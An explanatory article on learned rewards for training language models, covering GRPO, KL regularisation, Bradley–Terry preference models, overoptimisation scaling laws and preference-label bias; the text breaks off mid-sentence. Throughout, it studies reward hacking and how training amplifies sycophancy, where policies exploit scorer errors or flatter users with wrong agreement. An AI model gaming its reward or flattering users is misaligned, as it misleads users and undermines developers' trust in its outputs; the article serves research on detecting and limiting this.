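# Reward-model bias and the reliability of learned rewards for open-ended language tasks

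## What a learned reward is and when it is needed

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can supply the score for some tasks, but not for much of what people ask a chatbot, so developers train or prompt a second model to produce it. A score produced this way is called a learned reward. Summarisation, question answering and general assistance all came to depend on learned rewards early on (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

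Suppose one prompt asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, with the final answer in a box. A program can score the reply by comparing the contents of the box with 5050 and returning 1 or 0. A second prompt comes from someone whose father has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes, and who wants to know what this means and what he should do first. Hundreds of quite different replies would help, but some fluent ones would do harm. String comparison can't separate the helpful replies from the harmful ones, so the score has to come from a person or model that can interpret the text.

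*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes program-based scoring on a large scale. The developers checked boxed answers to mathematics problems by rule, used a compiler to evaluate code, and added an equally weighted reward for following the required format. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models open to exploitation during large-scale training. Rules can also fail, as when a checker that compares text marks "1/2" wrong because the key holds "0.5". Developers can therefore end up using a learned component even where an answer key exists. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a later system, ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5, used a language model to evaluate answers because of corner cases.

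### The scale from verifiable to non-verifiable tasks

Tasks fall on a scale according to how much a developer can write down in advance about a good answer. At one end are verifiable tasks, where a program checks the answer exactly against a key or a set of tests. Next are tasks with a reference answer, such as a science question with a model solution in prose. Correct replies vary in wording, so a language model has to decide whether a new one matches. Further along, a single reference no longer covers the good answers, but an expert can still write a rubric that lists what they should contain and avoid. At the far end are tasks that depend purely on preference. A reader can often say which of two poems is better, even if they can't say what a third poem would need.

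DeepSeek's practice covers most of this range. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used rules to score mathematics and code, and a reward model to compare free-form answers with a reference and to score creative writing without one. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still used rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify, but for tasks that are hard to verify it had replaced scalar reward models with rubrics and a model that evaluates answers by generating text.

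Where a task sits on this scale is partly the developer's choice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with different rewards. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's bare 1–10 rating, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when it saw a rubric derived from the reference. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which probably helps the rubric-trained model somewhat. Gunjal and colleagues also observe that an exact check is formally a rubric with one criterion of weight one, so there is no sharp break between exact checks and rubrics.

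A learned reward is therefore needed wherever the task is non-verifiable. It can also be useful on verifiable tasks, because a binary check on the final answer gives no credit or blame for the reasoning that led there. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) collects cases in which researchers added rubric rewards to verifiable ones for this reason, including one where the combination beat either reward alone.

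### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The rewards discussed here usually consist of a single score given after the last token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*), which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

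The loop is easiest to follow in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). First the policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments and 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues. The reward then scores each answer. From each score $r_i$ the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

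$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 7, 5, 4 and 4. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. An update to the model's weights then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers that of every token in the last two. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update. The updated policy then samples new answers, and the process repeats.

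An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how well an answer should score, and compares each answer's score with that estimate. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need this network. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

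Only comparisons within the group count, so a scorer's bias affects training only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If the scorer gives every answer two extra points, subtracting the group mean removes them and training is unaffected. But suppose four answers are equally good and the scorer adds a bonus of 0.1 to the longest. The longest answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. A bonus of 10 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size.

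Most versions of the loop also hold the policy near its starting point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from, $x$ the prompt and $y$ an answer. An answer that the trained policy writes ten times as often as the original did contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, and the divergence is the average of such terms over the trained policy's own answers. It is zero when nothing has changed. Training maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, with $\beta$ as the price of moving away. For this objective the ideal policy has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point: it multiplies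 the original probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by $e^2$, or 7.4. Two reward models can thus rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, if one spreads its scores more widely.

A policy can be optimised against a reward without training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers, the reward scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This changes the distribution of answers the user sees without changing the weights. Researchers conventionally compute the new distribution's KL divergence from the original as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Because best-of-N is simple, it is a common way to test a reward before a training run. However, its KL divergence is a poor guide to that of a training run.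 Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence for a similar gain.

### From preferences to scores

People find it hard to give an essay 6.3 points and much easier to say which of two essays they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a reader preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

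$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is 0.368, and the probability that a reader chooses A is 1/1.368, or 73%. Readers would be expected to choose B about 27% of the time, and under the model those choices are ordinary variation. The probability of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when A scores 2 points higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

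Developers train a reward model by showing it pairs of answers with the readers' choices and adjusting its weights so that the observed choices become probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the reader picked A and 1.31 if the reader picked B, so a surprising choice moves the two scores together more than an expected one moves them apart.

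The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101, and the reward model may have a different zero point for every prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. Lamparth and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices, including some that rely on a feature that merely accompanies quality.

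### Scalar reward models, judges and rubrics

A scalar reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer. The layer produces a single number for the prompt and answer together, instead of a probability for each possible next token. Gao and colleagues built theirs from GPT-3 models with such a "scalar head" and trained them on pairwise comparisons. A scalar reward model scores answers quickly, which suits training runs that need millions of scores. Its output includes no explanation, so an engineer has to run experiments to find out why one reply got 3.1 and another 2.4.

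A judge is a language model that evaluates answers by writing text. It can rate one answer on a scale or choose between two, and it may reason first. Gunjal and colleagues prompted an existing model, gpt-4o-mini, for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Developers can also fine-tune a judge on preference labels, or train the policy to act as its own judge, as DeepSeek did for V4. A judge's written reasons help with debugging, but whether reasoning also makes the reward harder to exploit is a separate empirical question.

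A judge with a rubric checks a reply against a list of weighted criteria for the prompt, and the reward combines its verdicts. For the diabetes question, one criterion might be that the reply recommends seeing a doctor about treatment, and another that it avoids promising a cure. In the datasets of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The developer can read and edit the criteria, which no one can do with the weights of a scalar model, but the verdicts still come from a language model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that a rubric is itself natural language, and that its ambiguities affect the reward along with its intended meaning.

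### Noise, bias and reward hacking

All three scorers make mistakes, and training responds to different mistakes in different ways. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developer wants.

Noise is error with no pattern, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button or a judge giving the same answer a 6 one day and a 7 the next. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error, and both quality and error follow a normal distribution. If the two vary equally, an answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is on average half a point better, so quality keeps rising as selection favors higher proxy scores. Noise in the labels also tends to average out as they accumulate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026)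 used a large reward model as the annotator and drew its choices at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Training small reward models on more of these noisy comparisons still led to better answers. The improvement followed the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though a little less closely.

Reward bias is a systematic dependence of the score on a feature that does not make the answer better, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Collecting more labels from the same source does not remove it. If annotators prefer long answers, a million comparisons capture that preference more precisely than a thousand.

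Whether a feature counts as irrelevant depends on the answers being tested. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if, for a given distribution of answers, the expected true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and the other features are held fixed. Among a starting model's answers, the longer ones may well contain more information. After a thousand training updates that favour longer answers, the extra words may be padding. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test the reward, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers the policy produces after training on that reward. Pan and colleagues describe the same difficulty, noting that as the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate to text ever further from its training data.

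Reward hacking happens during optimisation, when the proxy reward goes up while true quality stalls or falls. (Aouad and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which true reward has to fall.) A bias exists in the scorer before training begins, and it may never lead to hacking if the policy's answers hardly differ in the relevant feature or if the run stops early. Well-behaved noise cannot make quality decline by itself, but Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall as optimisation went on. They concluded that either the noise broke their assumptions or another mechanism was involved, and thought the most likely cause was the reward model's failure on answers unlike those it had learned from.

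### Proxy and gold rewards

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of true quality that is independent of the proxy. Human ratings are the natural choice, but tracing how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of them. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, a design that most later experiments have copied. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The policy never trained on the gold score, so a gap between the proxy and gold curves shows how far optimising the proxy has led the policy away from the gold reward.

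Later studies have used larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and sampled 8,192 answers to select from for each of 128 test prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trains smaller judges on its preferences. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, while one trained with a reasoning judge received high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

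The gold reward is itself a model, so the experiments capture the errors a small model makes in copying a large one, but not the large model's own errors about people. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what humans actually intend as their main limitation. They add that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, which could keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If the gold and proxy models both favour a confident tone, for example, the policy grows more confident and both scores rise, so the experimenter records an improvement where a human reader might find a less reliable answer. The experiments are good evidence that optimising a learned reward can make outputs worse, and of how the damage varies with data and model size. They are weaker evidence of how much quality a real system loses, and probably underestimate the loss wherever the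 two models share a bias.

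## How optimisation enlarges a small reward error

A reward model that slightly overrates one kind of answer can move the policy a long way towards it, because each update uses the whole score difference, including the error. The size of the shift depends on how hard the developer optimises. For KL-regularised training, it can be calculated with an exact formula.

### The exponential tilt

In symbols, the objective with its KL penalty is

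$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Its solution is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the second formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

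Suppose the starting policy gives a flattering answer to a prompt 20% of the time and a candid one 80% of the time. Both deserve the same score, but the reward model scores the flattering one 0.5 too high. Training multiplies the odds of flattery, which start at 1 to 4, by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% | 0.02 |
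| 0.5 | 2.72 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 1.45 |

The reward error is the same in all three rows. When the penalty for moving away from the original model is high, the error raises the share of flattering answers by nine percentage points. When the penalty is low, almost all answers become flattering, yet the KL divergence is only 1.45 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Even if every answer became flattering, it could not exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, because flattery can become at most five times as common as it was. A developer who monitors only the total KL divergence could therefore miss a complete change in a behaviour that was fairly common from the start.

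In practice the two answers would also differ in true quality. If the candid answer's true reward is 0.3 higher, the reward model's error still puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, training on the true reward would cut the probability of the flattering answer from 20% to 1.2%, while training on the proxy reward would raise it to 65%. Real training runs only approximate the ideal solution, but they move towards it.

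### Small score differences in GRPO

GRPO also amplifies small reward differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.01. The average is 7.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. Scores of 5, 6, 7 and 6 would produce the same update, so a gap of 0.02 points, which may reflect only the scorer's formatting bias, has the same effect as a gap of 2 points.

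The problem grows as the policy's answers become more alike in quality. Suppose a scorer adds 0.1 to answers that open with a compliment. In a group whose true qualities are 4, 5, 6 and 7, adding the bonus to the second answer changes its advantage only from −0.45 to −0.38. When all four are equally good, the same bonus gives that answer an advantage of 1.73, which is what the length bonus produced earlier and the highest possible in a group of four. A bias that had little effect early in a run can therefore dominate the updates later, without any change in the reward model.

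The division also weakens the KL penalty. The original GRPO applies this penalty separately from the normalised score, so dividing the reward by a spread $s$ has the same effect as keeping the raw reward and multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. For the group with a spread of 0.0071, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is in effect about 140 times weaker than the developer set it.

### What best-of-N selects

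Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the exact reweighting in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the policy's answers to the same prompt, selection multiplies its probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With N = 64, only about the top 6% of answers become more likely. An answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about a twelfth as likely.

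The average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected answers is best-of-N's KL divergence, $\log N-(N-1)/N$. For N = 64 it is 3.17 nats, more than twice the divergence that made flattery nearly universal in the table above. Best-of-N can also make flattery nearly universal with fewer samples. If the flattering 20% of answers always outrank the candid ones, even by a tiny margin, the user sees flattery 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% of the time with N = 16.

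### The rise and fall of gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what this kind of selection does to quality. In their experiment with proxy and gold reward models, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimised each proxy by PPO or best-of-N. They plotted the gain in gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that two simple formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

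The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $a$ sets the size of the early gain, and $b$ sets the size of a loss that grows with distance.

Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold reward under best-of-N peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to its starting level at $d=a/b$. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back where it started at $d=e^{a/b}$. The whole gain is therefore lost at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. With invented constants $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, best-of-N would do best at $d=2.5$, which is a KL of 6.25 nats and an N of roughly 1,400, and every further sample would, on average, make the chosen answer worse.

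Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't describe the very beginning of a run.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model scored it below the average answer. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts, and the gold model's scores are evidently unreliable for riddles.

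Optimising against larger proxies produced higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fit every proxy size, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Policy size had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

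Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of several strengths, the runs settled closer to the starting policy, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty. This follows from the tilt formula, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same distance from the start. Genuine quality and scoring error both count towards that reward, and the objective does not distinguish between them. A KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves without steering it towards real improvements. Gao and colleagues caution that their findings on the penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

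Fresh labels could change the direction in which the policy moves as well as how far it moves. If a developer trains a new reward model $k$ times during a run, and the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ each time, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a final gold reward $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this result by assuming that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they did not test it.

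### Later scaling laws

Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this to fit the policy directly to preference labels, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training.

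Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that quality still rises and then falls. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset. Runs with a loose constraint usually did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest hardly deteriorated under IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer instead of an ever larger one. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

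Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rates more firmly than they support the formula's logarithmic term. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO policy's implied reward ranked preference pairs and how good its summaries were. Training these policies never involved querying a reward model about unfamiliar text, so such queries cannot explain the fall in win rates. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the training problem, which does not fully constrain the policy.

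Neither study could say in advance where the peak would fall for a given amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for this in 2026. Their model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain is then roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

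where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms under the minimum are separate limits. A policy within $K$ nats of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, while the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Once the data limit binds, a larger KL budget brings no further improvement and gives the policy more room to exploit errors, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset.

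This means that adding preference data improves quality slowly. As the number of comparisons $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. Doubling the largest dataset would add less than 3% more. For their smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ fit about equally well, at 99.0%, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, the figure fell to 95–96%.

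The law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a version of the exponential tilt that reweights a fixed set of sampled answers. They did not train a policy, so it is still unknown whether a GRPO run follows the same law.

### Rare but enormous errors

Quality may fall, instead of levelling off, because a reward model occasionally makes an enormous mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when such mistakes make a KL penalty ineffective. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed,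 and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed over the starting policy's answers, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies' answers are no better than the starting policy's.

Suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of this second policy's answers are the same as before, so their quality is unchanged. If the probability of a score above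 $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

In theory, if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 2 were close to a normal distribution, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. One outlier made the larger model's scores for random strings ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dangerous, since a policy that used the best string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The condition for catastrophe therefore doesn't appear to hold for these two models.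 However, the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards are evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors.

Two common design choices also limit the effect of extreme scores. One is to have a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, since a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. The other is GRPO, which caps any answer's advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ answers, or 7.9 in a group of 64, however high the answer scores. Neither helps in the flattery example, where an error of half a point was enough to cause the problem.

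For heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the policy aimed at scores above 1,000 and 18.4 nats for the one aimed at scores above a million. The more extreme policy therefore receives a larger penalty, whereas under KL its penalty was almost zero. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, the change restrained extreme scores and brought proxy and gold rewards closer together. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that each time $\log N$ doubles, the top score in best-of-N rises by a factor of about 1.4 when the tails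 are normal, but by a factor of 4 when they shrink like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$.

If real reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't account for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues tentatively suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved high score also tend to make it worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. Even an unbiased proxy can fail when its error depends on quality. For example, a proxy might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on middling ones, as often too high as too low. The highest scores would then go to middling answers that were scored far too high, and quality would no longer rise with the score.

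### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It links reward error to quality, because a mistaken user may like a wrong reply that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues used the exponential tilt to work out when training makes sycophantic replies more common. "RLHF" in their title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is training on a reward learned from people's choices.

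Let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy agrees with a user's false belief on some prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) Training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

so agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak optimisation the change is approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the flattery example with $\beta=1$, the approximation gives 8 percentage points and the exact figure is 9.

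Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor $p(1-p)$ that a policy confident in its own knowledge, with $p$ near zero, is effectively safe from amplification. This holds when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, a small $p$ offers less protection than the factor suggests. With a reward gap of 0.5, an agreement rate of 1% rises to 1.6% at $\beta=1$ but to 60% at $\beta=0.1$.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the shift, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend more on the highest scores as $\beta$ falls. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the best 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at $\beta=2$ it becomes more common. At $\beta=0.5$, however, the few excellent corrections raise $m_0$ above $m_1$, and agreement becomes rarer. The average reward gap is therefore a reliable guide to the direction of the shift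 only early in a run.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them all with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The reward gap favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often after a challenge than after a guess. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all prompts could hide the large minority that pushed the policy towards agreeing with mistakes.

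They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a policy that had not produced those answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. A version of the same policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts.

The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, since the gap measured on one set of answers predicted behaviour on another. It is less certain that the gap measures a preference for agreement itself, because Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and did not control for length or tone. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models were also small compared with those in deployed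 systems.

The same analysis gives a correction that stops agreement from increasing. It subtracts $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief, whenever that amount is positive. In the flattery example, the amount is 0.5 at any value of $\beta$, exactly the size of the error. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all corrections that stop the increase, this one changes the trained policy least, but they have not tried it in training. The correction requires a detector of agreement, and a policy optimised against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

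Optimisation amplifies the reward gap but doesn't create it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons but gets the lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the gap is largest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. They have no data yet comparing these labels with those from other annotators.

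## Collecting preference labels and what a reward model learns from them

One or more models write the answers, an annotator chooses one, and the developer uses that preference label to train a reward model that began as a pretrained language model. The label records which answer the annotator chose, but not why. Bias can enter at every step, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish it from a judgement of quality.

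### The answers on offer

Annotators can express a preference only about features that differ between the answers. If every sampled reply to the diabetes question recommends seeing a doctor, the labels on that prompt don't show how much annotators value that recommendation.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour. Repeated sampling from a model often produced answers that were too alike, so the researchers added instructions, such as to write one piece of feedback for each rating from 1 to 5. Most of the behaviours still hardly varied across the answers, and the researchers kept only 89 for estimating what the labels reward. More labels on the same answers would have revealed little about the other 240.

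The choice of models also affects which features are correlated in the data. Suppose a developer takes half the answers from a strong model that writes at length and half from a weak model that writes briefly. The strong model's answers will usually win on merit, so length will predict the winner even if no annotator cares about it. Other features common in the strong model's answers, such as headings or a particular opening phrase, will also predict the winner.

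### The annotator's taste

An annotator can quickly see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user, but checking a medical claim may take ten minutes. Suppose annotators check the facts in 30% of pairs and otherwise choose the more confident answer. A confident wrong answer then beats a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this rate has to score the wrong answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points, which is a larger error than the 0.5 in the earlier flattery example.

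Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Lamparth and colleagues cite repeated findings that learned rewards rise with answer length and that policies trained with either reinforcement learning or DPO become wordier. The length findings are weaker evidence about annotators, because longer answers may contain more information or come from better models.

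Many developers now use language models as annotators because models cost much less than people. Pan and colleagues mention that these models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and that their choice can depend on the order in which the answers appear. The tendency to favour their own text matters most when the labelling model also wrote some of the answers.

### An AI labeller with a written constitution

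A developer might hope to override such tastes by giving the labeller written principles. Gaebler and colleagues gave the full Claude constitution to three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and asked each to pick the answer that best followed it. They then removed that answer and asked again, until they had a complete ranking. To find out what the rankings rewarded, they fitted a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's rubric scores,

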